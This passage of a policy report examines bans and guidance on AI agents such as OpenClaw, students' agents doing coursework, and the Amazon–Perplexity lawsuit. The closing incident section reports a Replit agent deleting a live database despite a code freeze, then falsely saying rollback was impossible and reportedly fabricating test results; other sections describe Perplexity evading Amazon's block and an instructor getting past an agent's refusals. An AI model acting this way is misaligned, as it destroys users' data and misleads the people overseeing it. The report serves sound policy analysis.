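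The central government also published advice on using OpenClaw more safely. The advice, from a vulnerability database under the industry ministry, was to install only the latest official version, grant minimum permissions and limit exposure to the internet. It included warnings against running the agent from an administrator account, installing skills that ask for passwords, and switching off audit logs. Users normally control OpenClaw through messaging apps, but the advice listed these as a risk too, since connecting one could give the agent excessive rights to read, change and delete files.

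### Regulators' warnings

On 16 March, Hong Kong's technology secretary, Sun Dong, said that government departments should not install OpenClaw "at the present stage" on computers linked to the government network (The Star, *Hong Kong warns govt departments not to install AI tool OpenClaw*, 2026). The same day, the privacy regulator, PCPD (2026), advised organisations and the public to give agents only the access a task requires, keep them separate from their own devices and servers, and avoid handing over bank details or passwords. CUHK cited this advice when it issued its notice eleven days later.

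The regulator's more detailed August guidance, PCPD (2026), states that AI agents "are not legal persons", so organisations remain accountable under Hong Kong's privacy law for the personal data their agents handle. Missouri S&T's rule makes the employee responsible for the agent, but under Hong Kong's guidance, a university that deployed an agent could not satisfy the regulator just by blaming the lecturer who used it.

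The August guidance also recommends logging what each agent did and when, the tools it used, the data it accessed and the reasons for its decisions. Most of these records would help someone investigate eighty wrong marks, though a model's explanation of what it did may be wrong. The regulator wants a human to keep final control over decisions that could significantly affect people, especially irreversible actions such as deleting personal data.

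Germany's BSI recommended OpenClaw only for IT professionals who know how to configure and secure servers, and advised running it on a dedicated system or in a sandbox, an environment that confines a program. Its condition for use is expertise, whereas Helsinki relies on research purpose and harmless data. Experts are less likely to leave the agent open to the internet by accident, but expertise offers less protection against prompt injection, which even the model's developers can't reliably prevent. The BSI's recommendation therefore makes most sense when the expert also uses a separate system.

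The Dutch data protection authority told people and organisations to keep OpenClaw off devices that hold sensitive information, such as customer data or financial records, according to BABL AI's *Dutch Data Protection Authority Warns OpenClaw AI Agents Pose Major Cybersecurity*. Singapore was more welcoming. A week after Helsinki's ban took effect, Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study that applies the country's framework for AI agents to the program. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) followed on 28 May and acknowledged both productivity gains and serious risks.

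These regulators all think a personal agent with broad access is dangerous, and several recommend the same separation and limited rights that Helsinki requires. They disagree about whether ordinary organisations can be trusted to set up those protections themselves.

### Which bans still stand

Neither CUHK's notice of 27 March nor Helsinki's of 28 May sets an end date. CUHK said it would keep monitoring the situation and give further guidance if necessary. The notices from UCLA Health and Central Florida are undated, so staff can't easily tell whether anyone has reconsidered them.

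The Chinese notices are the hardest to confirm because the authorities never published them. In July a Chinese national standards committee issued security guidelines for deploying and using AI agents, and Hong Kong's regulator based its August checklist on them. The guidelines don't establish that a state bank will now let its staff install OpenClaw.

*OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that excitement in China had also faded by September, and that the United States had more copies of OpenClaw running than China. Lower demand makes a ban easier to keep and reduces the pressure to review it.

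### The objection that bans produce worse clones

Adrian Cowell of Imperial College London argued in March that banning OpenClaw would backfire. Cowell accepts that the security concerns are legitimate but expects students and researchers to use agents anyway, so a ban would leave the institution with no say in how they use them. Cowell cites China, where "domestic clones shipped the same week the bans were announced", and says the technology split into versions that are harder to monitor and govern.

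The timing gives little support to the idea that the bans led Chinese companies to build their own versions of OpenClaw. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, launched its OpenClaw-based agent, MaxClaw, in late February. Bloomberg reported on 11 March that the notices had gone out "in recent days". By then Tencent, Alibaba and Moonshot had also released versions, several local governments were offering subsidies, and MiniMax's shares had risen nearly 640% in the two months since its listing. Companies had strong reasons to build these products whether or not state banks allowed OpenClaw. Some clones may well have appeared in the week of the bans, but that would not show that the bans caused them.

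Cowell's argument also depends on people having switched because of a ban. The Chinese companies were selling to the public, most of whom faced no restriction. Showing displacement would require evidence that, for example, employees of a bank that prohibited OpenClaw moved to MaxClaw or another version, and Cowell offers none. The later fall in interest doesn't settle the question, because the number of OpenClaw installations would also fall if people had moved to clones.

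The Chinese versions also probably weren't harder to govern, since Beijing can give orders to Tencent more easily than to an open-source project that began in Austria. A university in London would have much less influence over either. For a university, a clone is worse than the original if nobody has checked its code, or if it installs with one click and hides what permissions it takes. Hong Kong's regulator warns against one-click installation from unverified sources for this reason, and guidance from the Chinese vulnerability database is to avoid third-party copies.

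Cowell's prediction is more plausible for universities than the Chinese evidence suggests. Helsinki evidently expected people to look for substitutes, because it named three. People already get around other bans on AI tools, and an open-source agent is especially easy to rename. A researcher who loses access to OpenClaw on a work laptop might install a less familiar version on a personal one, where the university can't check.

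Helsinki partly addresses this by extending its ban to similar tools, so a researcher can't claim that ZeroClaw is allowed because the announcement mentions only OpenClaw. Institutions can also find some clones without knowing their names. Microsoft also suggests looking for applications to which users have recently granted extensive access to their accounts, which could reveal a clone the IT department has never heard of. This works even if the clone runs on a private laptop, as long as it connects through the service's official permission system. It would miss a clone that uses a browser session where the user is already logged in.

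Cowell recommends that institutions provide approved environments where researchers can run OpenClaw with clear limits on its data, and suggests NemoClaw, a version that the chipmaker Nvidia has hardened for companies. Helsinki's research exemption is already similar. Cowell's criticism therefore applies more to Central Florida, which mentions no exception, than to Helsinki or Colorado State.

Cowell would go further than Helsinki. Besides research pilots, Cowell wants universities to teach students how agents work and to try agents on routine research tasks such as preparing datasets and synthesising literature. Much of this can be done with open data and separate accounts, so Helsinki could widen its exemption beyond AI research without weakening any of its three conditions. For example, a historian could have an agent sort published archive catalogues.

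Cowell's comparison with Linux, the open-source operating system that universities learned to use and never banned, is less helpful because Linux doesn't read a stranger's email and decide to act on it. Universities could adopt Linux without letting an unpredictable program send messages in a professor's name, which most of the OpenClaw bans are meant to prevent.

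## Agents that log in as students and do their coursework

The bans on AI browsers and OpenClaw mostly guard against agents that make mistakes or follow an attacker's instructions. In a student's account, an agent can do harm even when it does exactly what the student asked. Suppose one of the lecturer's eighty students tells an agent to write the essay and submit it through the university's teaching platform. If the agent submits a good essay on time and changes nothing else, the lecturer still ends up marking work that the student didn't do.

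A university treats work submitted through a student's account as evidence of what that student can do. If an agent does the work, that evidence is worthless, even if the agent makes no mistakes. Requiring the student to approve each step wouldn't help, because the student wants the essay submitted and would approve everything. Wharton's argument about oversight has to change for this case, because it concerns account holders who may not know what their agents are doing. Here the student knows, and has a reason to hide it from the lecturer.

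Students also use their accounts for unmarked tasks, such as copying deadlines into a calendar, and an agent that does these tasks doesn't make anyone's marks less reliable. Cheating is therefore a strong reason to ban agents from assessed work, but a university needs another reason to ban them from the whole platform.

### What agents can do in an online course

Learning platforms such as Canvas, Blackboard and Brightspace hold a course's readings, quizzes, discussions and assignments. The University of Missouri System lists several demonstrations by educators of agents doing coursework. In one by David Wiley, OpenAI's agent logged in to Canvas, checked the to-do list, took a quiz and wrote a short assignment. Tim Mousel showed that such a tool could find and complete the assignments that were due. Norman (2025) opened a Brightspace quiz in the Comet browser and asked its assistant for the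 answers, without having to copy the questions into a chatbot.

Discussion forums are also vulnerable to AI agents. Yun Moh, a college instructional designer, gave ChatGPT's agent an exercise meant to help classmates get to know each other, and the agent introduced itself as Moh, according to The Verge's *Tech companies don’t care that students use their AI agents to cheat*.

In early 2026 Advait Paliwal, who had dropped out of a master's programme at Brown University, launched Einstein, an agent designed specifically for Canvas, according to an Inside Higher Ed report reproduced in UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026). 404 Media reported that its maker openly advertised that it would log in and do the student's classwork.

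These demonstrations show that agents can do coursework, but not how reliably they do it or how many students use them. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of online surveys, had a clearer design. It tested browser agents on a five-minute survey in February 2026. Google's Gemini agent refused in all 90 trials, inferring from the consent form that the survey required human answers. Perplexity's agent completed the survey in 7 of 30 attempts. Each time, it selected the answer saying it could not guarantee that it would avoid using AI. The survey page also registered its text as pasted, which allowed the researchers to detect it.

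Gemini's refusals don't show that it would refuse coursework, because an ordinary quiz may have no consent form. A statement at the top of a quiz saying that only the student may answer the questions might stop some agents, but probably not for long. Educators told The Verge that agents sometimes refused academic assignments, but the English instructor Anna Mills got around such refusals by telling OpenAI's Atlas browser to submit work without asking for permission.

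The quality of AI-written coursework is no longer much of an obstacle. A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that AI could complete almost all written assignments for undergraduates there (Spitalniak, 2026, *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says*). A student who uses a chatbot still has to open the course, copy the question and submit the answer, but an agent can do those steps too, so the student can skip the course entirely.

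### What Canvas and Blackboard can block

In 2025 Moh asked Instructure, the company that makes Canvas, to keep agents from logging in as students. In the request, *Block AI Agents from Logging in on Behalf of Students*, Moh suggested starting with robots.txt, the file site owners use to ask automated visitors to stay away, and perhaps arranging a hidden identifier with OpenAI. Nearly a month later, Instructure's executives replied that they would rather create new ways to use AI in teaching than simply block it. The company also told The Verge that it "will never be able to completely disallow AI agents" and can't control tools running on a student's own device.

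Replying to a request titled *Block AI Agents from Logging in to Canvas*, Renee Carney of Instructure's community team distinguished agents working in a browser where the student has signed in from scripts that connect to Canvas in other ways. Universities can restrict these scripts by limiting students' access tokens. California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), written for the state's community colleges, recommends eliminating student tokens except when absolutely necessary. But limiting tokens doesn't stop an agent that clicks through pages in the student's browser. Carney suggested only locked-down browsers, supervised exams and better assignments for dealing with those agents.

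Instructure also sells its own agent. Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent for Canvas* describes a tool that acts for a user through more than 500 of Canvas's software interfaces. An administrator must switch the tool on, and at first only administrators could use it. A university can therefore control Instructure's agent, but the same switch can't stop a student's copy of Comet.

Blackboard's maker similarly says, in *The Latest Front in the Battle for Academic Integrity*, that no platform can reliably detect agents. It says institutions can effectively prevent their use only where they control the network or the student's device, which may suit schools but seldom suits universities.

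Blackboard's *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) asks the companies that make agents to add a cryptographic signature to every request an agent sends, so that a platform could tell it from a person's. Blackboard promises to build tools for universities to track agents if the companies do this. The proposal is sensible, but students who wanted to cheat could look for an agent that didn't sign its requests, so a missing signature would not prove that a person was at the keyboard.

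### What the makers of agents say

In autumn 2025 a web developer, Amrit Nigam, posted a video of Comet completing work on the online course site Coursera and thanked Perplexity and its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas. Srinivas replied, "Absolutely don't do this." NDTV's *Comet AI Finishes Ethics Course, Perplexity CEO Says "Don't Do This"* identifies Nigam as a developer, although people often retell the exchange as a rebuke to a student. The article says the course was about AI ethics. Fortune (2025) describes a web design assignment that should have taken about 45 minutes, and a prompt that read only "Complete the assignment."

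Srinivas's reply is hard to take as company policy because Perplexity was advertising the same thing. The Verge found an advertisement from early October in which an actor told students that Comet could take quizzes for them. In another, a supposed student described classmates using it for multiple-choice homework. When asked about cheating, Perplexity's spokesperson said that people had used every learning tool since the abacus to cheat, and that cheaters in school "ultimately only cheat themselves." But cheating also harms students who did the work and compete with the cheaters for places and jobs, as well as anyone who relies on the qualification.

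OpenAI's vice president of education, Leah Belsky, told The Verge that helping students use AI to learn was a responsibility shared across education. Google paused a test of a "homework help" button in Chrome after teachers complained, but did not rule out similar shortcuts later.

The Modern Language Association, which represents scholars of language and literature, called in October 2025 for educators to have control over agents in their courses. In August 2026 The New York Times reported that AI companies still let their agents log in to Canvas and Blackboard and had not acted on educators' requests that agents identify themselves there, according to a Chinese summary of the report, IT之家's *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026). Perplexity argued that identification would endanger students' privacy and security.

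That argument has some merit. With a signature on every request, a university would also learn about harmless uses, and might learn that a student relies on an agent because of a disability. But a platform could check for agents only in quizzes and assignments, where the university has a good reason to know who is answering.

### Missouri's rule and other students' records

Universities have to rely on rules because neither the platforms nor the makers of agents keep agents out. The University of Missouri System tells teaching staff to keep unapproved agents out of Canvas and wants them to ask any students who use agents for a course to do the same. This is broader than a ban on cheating, since it would cover a student whose agent only looks up a deadline.

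Missouri's reason is that an agent may pick up information the platform restricts, such as the class roster. Some evidence suggests this happens. Pangram's *Cheating beyond ChatGPT* describes research by Yash Vekaria and others at the University of California, Davis, which found that AI assistants added to browsers collected students' academic records on platforms like Canvas and shared them with other sites. The study dates from late 2024, before AI browsers were common, but Vekaria expects those to be at least as risky because the assistant can see everything the user does. Pangram sells software for detecting AI-written text, so it has an interest in the subject.

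Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), institutions that receive federal education funds generally need a student's written consent before they disclose identifiable information from that student's education records. A university may share records without consent with a contractor that does work its own staff would otherwise do, if the university directly controls how the contractor uses and keeps the records. It may also release basic details such as names, unless the student has opted out.

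The lecturer works for the university, so letting an AI browser send the list of marks to a company without a university contract could well be a disclosure that FERPA forbids. FERPA offers much less protection when a student's agent sends out classmates' names and discussion posts, because it binds institutions, not students, and the university was entitled to let the student see them. Classmates lose the same privacy whether a lecturer's or a student's agent sends their data, so Missouri's request to students protects them where FERPA may not.

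Carney wrote that unauthorised automated access "doesn't introduce a new exposure" under FERPA and is mainly a matter of setting permissions correctly. This is true of what an agent can see, which is no more than its user can see. But permissions inside Canvas don't control what happens to a page after an agent sends it to the agent's maker.

### Locking down exams

The University of Kansas advises instructors to consider Respondus LockDown Browser for online exams. Students install this program before the exam, and it limits what else they can reach on the computer while they answer. Kansas says only that it can help to keep out "some AI agents". Missouri is more confident. University of Missouri System's *AI testing threats and countermeasures* rates each way of holding an exam, including with Honorlock, a service that watches students through a camera:

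| Type of exam | AI agents | Hidden use of AI, such as a phone in the lap |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, in the room | Prevents | Makes difficult |
| Canvas, in the room | Makes difficult | Makes difficult |
| LockDown Browser, in the room | Prevents | Makes difficult |
| Canvas, online and unsupervised | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| LockDown Browser, online | Prevents | Vulnerable |
| Honorlock with its browser guard, online | Prevents | Makes difficult |

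LockDown Browser prevents an agent from taking an exam for a student at home, but the student can still photograph the questions with a phone. The browser makes cheating slower and more deliberate without preventing it, and Missouri concedes in *The scope of the problem* that it "is not a complete solution". It also doesn't protect essays, which students write over several weeks on their own computers.

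For online assignments in smaller classes, Missouri suggests asking students to record a short explanation of how they did the work. They might pick a quiz question they got wrong and explain their mistake. An agent could write the script, but the student would at least have to read it aloud. Missouri also warns that paranoia may damage an instructor's relationship with students as much as AI does.

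### Courses in autumn 2026

By August 2026, The New York Times was reporting that some students were handing entire online courses to agents, which watched the lectures, took the quizzes and joined the discussions. This could affect much of American higher education. In *Six Words and a Login*, the blogger rawveg cites federal data showing that in autumn 2024 about 55% of students took at least one online course and 26.5% studied only online. The data don't show how many of these students use agents to do their coursework.

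Universities have not found a technical solution. In October, AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) reported that they were turning away from software meant to detect AI-written work. Such software would be no use on a multiple-choice quiz anyway. Some institutions are going back to supervision. Princeton ended more than a century of unsupervised exams after an AI cheating scandal, and the University of Chicago's law school banned laptops, tablets and phones from first-year classes.

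Online courses can't easily copy them. The University of Georgia's *Assessment in Online Courses in the Age of AI Agents* (2026) recommends responding according to the type of course and the number of students. According to the paper, students are most tempted to avoid the work in compulsory courses that don't interest them. If those courses are also large, an instructor may have no time to question each student about an essay. Carole Sewell, of the California State University system, told The New York Times that she had received no guidance on discouraging students from using AI, but had been given more opportunities to learn to use it herself. The system has a multimillion-dollar agreement with OpenAI.

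### Disabled students who need an agent

California Virtual Campus warns that returning to in-person supervision and handwritten exams would burden disabled students, working adults and others who depend on online study the most. A student who chose an online course because travelling is difficult might be unable to finish it if the exams were in person.

A ban on agents can also exclude disabled students directly. A student who can't use a mouse or keyboard may find that ordinary speech software fails on a badly designed quiz page. An agent could read out the options and select the one the student names. The student would still be answering the questions, so the quiz would measure their knowledge as well as it measures anyone else's. Missouri's rule would forbid this unless the university had approved the agent. Neither Missouri's guidance on agents nor Kansas's mentions an exception for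 disability.

Robert Morris University's *Academic Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (August 2026) forbids students from using agents to complete any coursework unless another part of the policy allows it. It exempts any technology that the university's accessibility office has formally prescribed for a student. More generally, it allows AI tools that help with a disability, provided they only remove barriers and "do not fundamentally alter the nature of the course." American disability law uses a similar test when a student asks a university to change its requirements.

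The test works well for the student answering the quiz by voice, because the quiz doesn't measure the ability to select an option. It is harder to apply to a student whose disability affects planning. An agent that breaks an essay into stages and reminds the student of each one might only remove a barrier in a history course, but in a research methods course it could be doing work the instructor wants to assess. Robert Morris leaves such decisions to teaching staff and the accessibility office, who know the course and the student.

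Even if a student has permission to use an agent to select their chosen answers, the university can't tell from the clicks Canvas records who chose them, since the agent could usually do that too. The accessibility office could reduce this risk by prescribing a tool that can operate the page but can't answer questions. If no such tool worked, the university would have to trust the student or have someone watch the exam.

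## Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over agents in customer accounts

University rules on agents bind staff and students, but not the companies that make the agents. Amazon sued one of those companies, Perplexity, on 4 November 2025 over the agent in its Comet browser, which was placing orders for Amazon's customers. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly entering customer accounts and disguising the agent as a person browsing. The customers had authorised the agent but Amazon had refused it, so the case tests whether a system's owner can keep out an agent that an account holder wants to use.

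So far, Amazon has failed to use the main US law against hacking to keep Comet out. It can still rely on its terms of use and on technical blocks. No appeals court has decided in this case whether a customer's permission can override Amazon's refusal.

### How the dispute began

About a year before the lawsuit, Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using agents in its store. Perplexity agreed, then started again when it released Comet, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports the complaint's claims that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customer accounts, and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got round it. On 31 October, Amazon (2025) sent Perplexity a formal letter saying that it was not authorised to enter the store or customers' accounts with "disguised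 or obscured" agents.

Judge Smith's appeal ruling in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) places at the centre of the dispute Perplexity's choice not to announce in the user-agent string that an agent was active. This string is a short description of the browser that the browser sends to websites. The companies still disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon's first successful block.

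If Perplexity had identified its agent, Amazon could have distinguished the agent's requests from a customer's, which is what Wharton wants for Penn's systems. Amazon could also have blocked all the agent's requests, so Perplexity had a reason to avoid identification even if its agent was harmless.

Comet runs on the customer's computer. When the customer asks its agent to find an item, the agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The customer's browser makes the requests to Amazon. The agent borrows the customer's login, as the lecturer's agent does to enter marks, but part of the decision-making happens on Perplexity's servers.

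### The law on unauthorised access

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1984 to deal with hacking. It is mainly a criminal law, but it also lets companies sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information that way, and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year. Amazon made a similar claim under California law.

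Three earlier cases bear on what counts as access and who can authorise it.

- **Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016).** Power ran a site that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. With its users' consent, it sent promotional messages through Facebook, and it carried on after Facebook told it in writing to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held Power liable. Power could reasonably have taken its users' consent as permission at first, but not after Facebook's letter. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. The friend's permission does not oblige the bank to let that person in.
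- **Van Buren v. United States (2021).** A police officer in Georgia searched a number-plate database in return for money. Department policy forbade this, but the officer's login gave access to the database. The Supreme Court held that misusing information the officer was entitled to obtain did not violate the CFAA. It described access as entering a computer system or a particular part of one.
- **hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022).** hiQ collected information from LinkedIn profiles that anyone could see without signing in. The Ninth Circuit thought the CFAA probably did not forbid this, because a page open to everyone requires no authorisation.

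Facebook v. Power Ventures was Amazon's best precedent, because in both cases a platform had told a company to stay out of accounts whose owners had let it in. hiQ v. LinkedIn was less useful to Perplexity, because it concerned public profiles, while Amazon's customer accounts are behind a password.

### What the courts decided

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Federal district court in San Francisco | Barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's systems until the case was over |
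| Mid-March | Ninth Circuit | Put that order on hold during the appeal |
| 4 August | Ninth Circuit | Cancelled the order and sent the case back |
| 10 September | Ninth Circuit | Left its August ruling in place |

The March order was a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can make before trial if the side asking for it is likely to win. Judge Maxine Chesney, who had earlier called it a close decision, found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She relied on Power Ventures and ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Under her reasoning, a customer's consent can't protect the agent's maker once Amazon has refused access.

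Perplexity offered two main defences on appeal, both quoted in MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*. The first was that Perplexity never accessed Amazon, any more than Apple does when somebody shops there in Safari. The second was that if its agent did access Amazon, the account holders had authorised it. The second defence expresses Perplexity's broader position that an agent has the permissions of the user it serves.

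The Ninth Circuit accepted the first defence. Smith reasoned that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, so the agent could only be a tool. The judges concluded that the customer had used that tool to enter Amazon's computers. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but that alone did not amount to entering Amazon's servers.

The judges also worried that if Perplexity were breaking a criminal law, its customers might be guilty of helping it. Courts read ambiguous criminal laws in favour of the accused, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant to expose people to prosecution for using a shopping assistant.

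Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the judges either. Amazon said the agent might miss the best price or delivery option, but the judges found this kind of damage abstract, and customers had chosen to use the agent. Amazon's expert offered only one security example involving a shopping site, which was not Amazon.

The court found that Perplexity probably did not access Amazon's computers, so it did not need to decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, and it did not rule on the company's claim that a user's permission is enough. Smith also limited the decision to the facts before the court. This left open other kinds of legal claim, and new evidence could still show that Perplexity controlled the agent closely enough to enter Amazon's servers.

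The treatment of Power Ventures is the least satisfying part of the ruling. Smith noted that the earlier court had simply assumed that Power accessed Facebook. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the assumption was wrong or why Perplexity should be treated differently. Amazon argued in its request for a rehearing that the court had failed to apply its own precedent and had weakened owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (as summarised by MLex, 2026).

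A better distinction between the cases is that Power's own computers connected to Facebook, which tried to block their network addresses, whereas Comet's requests come from the customer's machine. If that difference matters, an agent running on its maker's virtual computer, as ChatGPT's agent mode did, could still break the law after the site's owner has refused it. It would be odd for the law to depend on where the software runs, because the agent might do the same things in the account either way. But the CFAA is about entering computers and was never designed to decide how people may delegate their shopping.

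### Refusing agents by contract

A footnote in the August ruling says that Amazon may still regulate access through the terms it sets for its users. Amazon did this on 20 September, when it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, and showing customers a message that access by an unauthorised agent violated its Conditions of Use. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had refused to remove Amazon from Muse. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) points out that Amazon could not list Muse in its robots.txt file because the agent gave no name.

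On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relied on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The court's ruling depended on the judges' understanding of how Comet reaches Amazon's store, so Amazon might also revive its hacking claim if it can prove that understanding wrong.

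Amazon has a clearer contract claim against a customer than against Perplexity, because the customer accepted the Conditions of Use. Amazon would have to show that Perplexity also accepted them or is legally responsible for its users' breaches. Contract claims can succeed, as when LinkedIn lost its early argument under the CFAA but later persuaded a district court that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

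News outlets had reported no decision on the amended complaint by early December 2026. The March order is no longer in force, so Perplexity may offer its agent for use on Amazon while the case continues. But the August ruling does not require Amazon to serve that agent or stop trying to block it.

### Amazon's commercial interest

Amazon says it wants agents to operate openly, as food delivery apps do with restaurants, and to respect a business's decision not to take part. It also told reporters that Meta's agent, Muse, appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent could use passwords without seeing them.

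Amazon could also lose advertising revenue, because an agent looking for a particular kettle doesn't browse sponsored products. SiliconANGLE suggested that the loss could reach tens of billions of dollars. Amazon also competes with these agents. Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) describes the assistant that Amazon added to its own search bar in May. Perplexity accuses Amazon of suppressing a competitor, while Amazon says it is concerned about a worse shopping experience.

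Amazon's request to Meta makes the commercial explanation more plausible. Amazon asked Meta to remove it altogether. If Amazon had wanted only disclosure and safe handling of passwords, it could have made those conditions for entry. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. Amazon may have good security reasons for each refusal, but a company that profits from keeping rivals out shouldn't be the only judge of whether their agents are safe.

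### The argument for a right to delegate

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, offer an economic argument for giving account holders more say. They ask whether someone who may do a thing in an account by hand should also be free to have an agent do it. Their proposed right has four limits:

- the user can withdraw the agent's access at any time;
- the agent acts as the user's representative and does not become a new account holder;
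- it can do only what the user's account already permits;
- the right covers how the user exercises existing permissions and creates no new ones.

They object to leaving the decision with the platform because of what economists call hold-up. After users have spent time setting up an agent and its maker has spent money adapting it to a site, the platform can shut the agent out or demand a share of the benefit. Users and makers who expect this will invest less.

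Zhang and Xu model a bargain between user, maker and platform, and divide the gains by the Shapley value. This formula gives each party its average contribution across all the orders in which the parties could join. To take an invented example, suppose a maker could spend 25 on a feature that creates 60 of value. If the platform has a veto, the feature is worth nothing unless all three agree, so each receives 20. The maker would lose 5, so it does not build the feature, even though the three together would have gained 35. Without the veto, the user and maker receive 30 each, so the maker builds it.

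If platforms can't veto agents, an agent's maker will spend too little on preventing it from leaking other people's data or overloading the site, because the maker doesn't bear all of the resulting harm. Zhang and Xu therefore reject an unlimited right to delegate. They propose certifying agents that meet requirements including explicit authorisation from the user, records that others can audit, limits on how fast the agent sends requests, and restrictions on the data it takes. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but it could still exclude uncertified agents.

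Comet might not qualify for the proposed right, which doesn't cover agents that override access controls, as Amazon says Comet did in August 2025. But the right would also prevent Amazon from turning away a certified agent just to protect its advertising.

The proposal depends heavily on who certifies the agents. Amazon could write a standard that no rival passed, while the agents' makers might write one that was too weak. Zhang and Xu's simulations illustrate how their model behaves and don't estimate any real dispute, so they can't show how much a veto hurts shoppers or how much harm it prevents.

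### What carries over to a university or employer

The August ruling gives universities little reason to abandon their bans. A university can still restrict agents through its acceptable use policy, employment contracts and technical blocks, as Amazon can through its terms. The university would have more trouble using the CFAA against the maker of an agent that runs on a lecturer's laptop. The ruling binds federal courts in nine western states, including California and Oregon but not Pennsylvania or Missouri, and courts elsewhere may disagree.

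If a court applied the same reasoning to the eighty marks, it would treat the lecturer, rather than the agent's maker, as having entered the marks system. This fits the University of Vermont's advice to treat an agent's actions as one's own, though the judges were interpreting a single word in a hacking law and didn't decide who is liable for wrong marks. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) warns that users might therefore be the ones violating hacking law. A lecturer who breaks a rule against agents in a system they may enter is probably safe under Van Buren, although the Supreme Court left open whether a written policy alone can put part of a system off limits. The risk would be greater if the lecturer deliberately sent an agent into files they had no right to open. Discipline suits ordinary breaches better than hacking law does.

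Much of the argument for a right to delegate doesn't apply to staff accounts. An Amazon customer shops for themselves, mostly using their own orders, addresses and payment details. The lecturer has an account because of their job, and employers routinely decide how staff do their work. The account also gives access to other people's records. The lecturer can't consent for eighty students to an outside company receiving their marks, and the university has legal duties to those students whatever the lecturer agrees to. Zhang and Xu themselves find platform control more attractive where protecting identity or third parties matters most.

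Their argument is stronger for a student who wants an agent to copy deadlines from Canvas into a calendar. The student is using their own access for their own purposes, and an agent limited to that page would affect nobody else. Universities also have less commercial reason than Amazon to block agents, since they don't sell advertising beside students' marks. But their suppliers may have such a reason. Instructure sells an agent for Canvas, so a university shouldn't simply accept its word on which outside agents are unsafe.

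Amazon's customers can take their agents to another shop, but students can't submit essays, and lecturers can't enter marks, through another university's platform. Refusing an agent therefore harms them more, especially if a disability makes the page hard to use without one. A university has stronger grounds than Amazon for controlling access to its systems, but also more reason to explain each refusal and offer a safe alternative.

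## Incidents in which agents misused access they had been given

The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's evidence of harm too abstract, and the University of Helsinki banned OpenClaw before anyone there had reported damage. Three incidents elsewhere did cause damage. A coding agent deleted a company's live database in July 2025, and an OpenClaw agent deleted a Meta researcher's email in February 2026. In October 2026, thieves used an internal AI tool at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, to help steal about $6.3 billion. A ban on agents working under a user's login might have prevented the email deletion, but probably not the other two incidents.

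### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days having an agent build a web app around a database of business contacts. The agent was from Replit, a platform for building and running software. Lemkin then declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, but later found that the agent had deleted the database. Fortune (2025) reported that it held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

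Lemkin had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). If the agent had obeyed, he could have refused the deletion. But the freeze and the instruction were only text for the model to follow, and nothing in the platform stopped the agent from changing the live database.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it was impossible to roll the app back to an earlier saved state. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data, according to the blogger Vanlightly. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent reportedly fabricated test results and other data. Reports often quote the agent's statement that it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence about the cause, because a model generates its explanations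 the same way it generates its other output, and this one had just been wrong about the rollback.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", offered a refund and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. That separation protects live data even if an agent ignores every instruction. David C recommends such safeguards against prompt injection, and they work just as well against an agent's mistakes.

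A ban on agents that act under a user's own login would not have helped Lemkin. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, the app, the database and the agent were all inside Replit, so the agent apparently used access that the platform had deliberately given it. The case is a problem for Wharton's central recommendation, which would permit agents that use mechanisms intended and documented for them, because Replit's agent had such a mechanism. However, the user had no way to limit what the agent could reach, which Wharton also requires.

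Vanlightly mentions a similar accident that happened a few days later. Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that people run from the command line, deleted the files of a user who was only trying it out.

### Summer Yue's inbox

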